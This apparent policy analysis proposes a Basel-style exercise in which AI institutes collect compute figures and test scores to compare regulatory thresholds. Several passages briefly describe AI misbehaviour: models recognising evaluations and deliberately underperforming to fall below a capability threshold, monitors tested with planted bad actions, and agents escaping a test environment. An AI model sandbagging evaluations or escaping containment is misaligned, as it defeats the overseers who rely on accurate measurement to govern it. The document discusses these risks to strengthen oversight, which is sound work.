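To measure capability, a national institute runs tests that no developer has seen, giving each model the same tools and budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. The budgets have to be fixed because capability can depend on how much computation a model uses to answer. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to methods that increase this computation, while laws on frontier AI largely assume that capability comes from larger training runs.

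To measure safeguards, testers try the same harmful requests on every model, with the same access and number of hours, and record how many succeed. They also plant known bad actions among an agent's ordinary ones and count how many the developer's monitor flags. Without this second test, a low count of blocked actions could mean either that the agent behaves well or that the monitor misses bad actions.

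A developer sends the return to the institute in its home country. The institute checks it, replaces the company's name with a code and forwards the figures, but not the model or the test transcripts, to a small secretariat. The institute can check compute figures more easily than a bank supervisor can check a hypothetical capital requirement, because the training run has already happened and left chip logs and electricity bills. Wheatley reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

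An institute from a second country repeats the tests on some of the models, and there is reason to expect different results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of one of Anthropic's models, suggests that the company's internal scores may be higher than independent ones because the company optimises more for its own tests, though the author had not confirmed this.

Suppose 3 of 20 returns are seriously wrong and the second institute picks four models at random. The chance that it misses all three is:

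17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 = 49%

With eight models, the chance falls to 19%. A sensible sample would include some models chosen at random and the rest from those just below a possible threshold, where a developer gains most from a low figure.

### Twenty models and two kinds of threshold

Eight developers, A to H, report 20 models. The score is out of 100, measured at the smaller token budget. The last column shows whether experts who spent weeks on each model judged that it could seriously help an amateur carry out a particular kind of attack. Developers could not supply that column in a return, so it has to come from separate research.

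| Model | Compute (10^25 operations) | Test score | Dangerous, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 88 | yes |
| B1 | 45 | 85 | yes |
| C1 | 30 | 79 | yes |
| A2 | 14 | 74 | yes |
| D1 | 13 | 66 | no |
| B2 | 12 | 58 | no |
| C2 | 11 | 55 | no |
| E1 | 9 | 68 | no |
| A3 | 7 | 71 | yes |
| D2 | 6 | 62 | yes |
| F1 | 5 | 64 | yes |
| G1 | 3.5 | 52 | no |
| B3 | 3 | 49 | no |
| E2 | 2.5 | 44 | no |
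| C3 | 2 | 41 | no |
| A4 | 1.5 | 38 | no |
| H1 | 1.2 | 35 | no |
| D3 | 0.8 | 29 | no |
| F2 | 0.6 | 25 | no |
| G2 | 0.3 | 18 | no |

Seven models are dangerous. The next table shows how many of them each threshold catches and misses, and how many harmless models it also catches.

| Threshold | Models covered | Caught | Missed | Caught needlessly | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
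| Compute above 10^26 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Compute above 4 × 10^25 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Compute above 10^25 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Score above 70 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Score above 60 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Score above 50 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The threshold of 10^26 misses three dangerous models, A3, D2 and F1, whose developers achieved more with less computation. It also covers three larger models that are harmless. Lowering it to 4 × 10^25 would cover every dangerous model and add one more harmless one. But that number is fitted too closely to this sample. If new methods cut the computation needed to a third, the successors of A3, D2 and F1 would take between 1.7 and 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would miss all three. A threshold of 10^25 would still cover them.

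A score threshold of 60 does better than any of the compute thresholds, but someone has to test a model to learn its score. A rule could use compute to determine which models developers must test, and the score to determine which of those face further duties. If developers must test every model above 4 × 10^25 operations, they test 11 models, and nine face further duties. If the threshold is 10^25, they test 17, and the same nine face further duties. The six extra tests help guard against later models that reach 60 with less compute.

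How to choose between a missed model and a needless one is a matter of values. Suppose missing a dangerous model is *m* times as bad as burdening a harmless one:

cost of a threshold = *m* × models missed + models caught needlessly

The loss is 3*m* + 3 for a threshold of 10^26 and 10 for a threshold of 10^25, so the lower threshold is better whenever *m* is above about 2.3. The returns don't contain the value of *m*. Someone who fears a catastrophe will set it far higher than 2.3, while someone who considers the danger remote may not.

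The test conditions can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the larger token budget raises D2's score to 76, F1's to 72 and E1's to 73, and leaves every other model on the same side of 70. A threshold of 70 then catches all seven dangerous models and only one harmless one. An official who had seen only the first set of scores might have lowered the threshold to 60, when the problem was that the first token budget was too small.

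The sample is also only twenty models, so a difference of one or two is too little evidence for setting an AI threshold. The 10^26 threshold misses three of seven dangerous models, or 43%. If the experts were wrong about F1 alone, it misses two of six, or 33%.

### What a competitor could work out

A published total can expose the companies behind it when only three or four of them take part. Suppose A, B and C alone report their largest models, and the organisers publish an average of 45 × 10^25 operations. A multiplies by three and subtracts its own figure:

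3 × 45 − 60 = 75

B and C together therefore used 75. If A's analysts already believe that B used between 40 and 50, they can infer that C used between 25 and 35. If B has disclosed its figure, A knows C's exactly. With a fourth company, A would learn only the sum for three rivals, which is less useful but still helpful to a firm that follows them closely.

Repeated rounds reveal more. If only A and B take part at first, their total is 105. If C joins six months later and the total rises to 135 while A and B have trained nothing larger, C used 30. Encrypting the returns so that even the secretariat sees only the total would not help, because subtracting the first total from the second still gives C's figure.

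The remedy is to publish counts instead of totals. From "Ten models from eight developers used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations", a legislator can see how many more models a lower threshold would cover, while A learns almost nothing about C. The legislator will also want to know how many of those ten models are dangerous. Three are, each from a different developer. The Federal Reserve's rule for its bank totals, which is the standard protection, requires at least four contributors, so it would hide this count, the most useful number in the exercise.

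The organisers could ask the three developers for permission to publish the number, or report only that it is "between one and five". METR used another safeguard in its review of Anthropic, keeping the right to disclose whether the company had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence.

Competition law raises a similar problem, since rivals that know one another's costs and plans may compete less. For many years American authorities said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs among health-care providers if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it is still a useful benchmark. The largest models of the eight developers used 166.7 × 10^25 operations in total. That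 total fails the one-quarter test because A accounts for 36% of it and B for 27%, while the count of ten models passes because no developer has more than two.

Companies would also be reporting to an authority and not to each other, which would lower their legal risk. A law requiring them to report would lower it further. The risk is greater if developers agree on common limits among themselves, since that could look like an agreement to restrict output.

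### Nine months in a fast-moving field

Epoch AI keeps a Capabilities Index that combines many tests into one scale, and in September 2026 it put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year. Over the nine months that Basel results take to appear, that comes to:

14 × 9 ÷ 12 ≈ 10 points

By the time the results appeared, the best models would be about ten points ahead of those in the sample. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the company's best score rose by about eight points in two months in early 2026. A single release could therefore make a study almost as outdated as nine months of average progress would.

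This is a serious objection to copying the Basel timetable, but a much weaker one to the exercise itself. Twenty models are easier to process than 150 banks, and the return is far shorter than the Committee's workbook. If developers reported each model when they finished training it, and the secretariat published updated counts six weeks later, the delay would amount to about 1.6 points. A quick exercise would have to leave out anything that needs long interpretation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's review of a single company drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews. METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible readings. Less time also means fewer checks, and the Committee failed to catch its error in the end-2024 results even with nine months to find it.

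The pace of AI progress is a deeper problem for any fixed threshold. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that an international body would struggle to set standards that kept up. A legislature could reduce the problem by writing a procedure for updating the threshold into law instead of a number. For example, the threshold could fall each year in line with the measured fall in the computation needed to reach a given test score. The exercise would supply that measurement if the institutes kept some tests unchanged between rounds.

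### Missing powers, missing losses and missing companies

Banks answer the survey voluntarily, but the authority that sends it can also demand the data. Most AI institutes have no such power. Mehta would give the role in the United States to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, but acknowledges that neither can compel reports on AI incidents or enforce anything. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to turn their institutes into regulators with legal authority over models above certain compute thresholds and capability levels.

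Waiting for that would take years, and a pilot does not need it. Developers already give the UK's AISI access by agreement, and they might also have a commercial reason to join. The advocacy group ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, a company has much to gain from helping to replace those criteria with a numerical threshold it can plan for. But it will also prefer a threshold that exempts its own models, and an institute without legal powers can do little about a developer that drops out when the results look bad.

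A refusal can change the result disproportionately. If D and F decline, five of the remaining models are dangerous and the 10^26 threshold misses only one of them, A3. The share it misses falls from 43% to 20% because the companies with efficient models stayed away. The organisers should name the companies that refused and publish a range. With D2 and F1 unknown, the organisers could report only that the threshold misses at least one dangerous model and possibly several more. The institutes could narrow the range by testing any released models of D and F as ordinary customers.

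The lack of a loss record is harder to overcome. The Basel working group could compare its 7% with up to 29 years of bank losses, but there is no similar series of AI catastrophes, so the "dangerous" column depends on expert judgement. Researchers can improve on bare opinion by running controlled trials of how far amateurs get with and without a model, and by recording near misses such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment. That evidence would still cover only abilities and single incidents. It could not give the yearly probability of a disaster, so an AI threshold will rest on judgement more than the 7% did.

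Unlike mortgages, models can also distort their own results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those tests examined behaviour rather than ability, and a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily underperform. But Mehta cites experiments in which models chose to do worse on tests they recognised. If A3 deliberately scored 58 instead of 71, it would fall below a capability threshold of 60.

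Institutes can make tests look more like ordinary work, train a copy of the model to do its best on the task, and treat every score as a lower limit, but none of these fully solves the problem. However, a model cannot lower the number of operations that went into it, so A3, at 7 × 10^25 operations, would still be above a compute threshold of 4 × 10^25. This is a good reason to keep compute in the rule even if test scores are the better guide to danger.

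### National security and US–Chinese participation

A file listing which models could help with an attack, and which requests got past their safeguards, would be valuable to spies and criminals. The home institute should therefore keep the details and forward only scores in broad bands. The re-runs are harder to arrange, because an institute from another country needs access to the model. It could work on the developer's premises, through an interface that never exposes the model's internals. For the most sensitive tests, a separate team from the same country would have to do the re-runs instead, which is a weaker check.

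Companies also have reason to fear their own governments. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to monitor a company's capabilities, demand backdoors or punish a firm that had fallen out of favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on the use of the data, court review and an expiry date, so that the system ends unless the legislature renews it. Keeping the return short also helps, because it gives officials less data to misuse.

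The United States and China both sit on the Basel Committee, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) includes both countries in one of its three possible groupings for AI standards. Neither is likely to let the other inspect its leading models, but each could run the same exercise at home and exchange only the final counts, for example that a threshold of 10^26 covers five models in one country and two in the other. The weakness is that neither could check the other's counts, so a government that wanted a lenient threshold could distort its own.

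If a Chinese model is free for anyone to download, an institute in London or Washington can partly check it without asking its developer, by testing the model and counting its parameters from the file. Unless the developer discloses how much training data it used, the institute can only roughly estimate the compute. If China stayed out of the exercise, the results could still show whether a Californian threshold suits American developers, but they could not support a worldwide threshold.

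### Who could host it

The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No other candidate could speak for as many countries. But the panel's job is to assess published science, and part-time experts from dozens of countries are not well suited to holding commercial secrets or running tests. The panel would be better suited to interpreting the results than to holding the data that companies submit.

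The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has the opposite strengths. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories could start a pilot quickly because they have already accepted outside testing in principle. However, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. With so few frontier developers, an average would expose its contributors' data, and omitting Google alone could skew the result.

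The European AI Office can compel answers, which makes it the strongest collector. But it may be the least welcome host, because a developer will hesitate to volunteer a doubtful figure to a body that can fine it. The financial institutions in Basel have long experience with confidential returns, and AI is already on their agenda. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, calling on authorities to support the safe release of frontier models (FSB (2026)). But the FSB is mainly concerned with cyberattacks on banks, and it does not test AI models.

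The network of government AI institutes looks like the best place to start, because its members have technical staff and have practised running the same tests together, and some already have access to unreleased models. They could lend a few people to a secretariat, as central banks do in Basel, and pass the published counts to the UN panel for countries outside the network. The secretariat would be best placed in an institute that cannot issue fines, with the AI Office supplying the European returns. To attract Google and Meta, the members would probably have to promise in writing that no regulator could use a company's return against it. The AI Office may be unable to promise this about information it has the legal power to demand.
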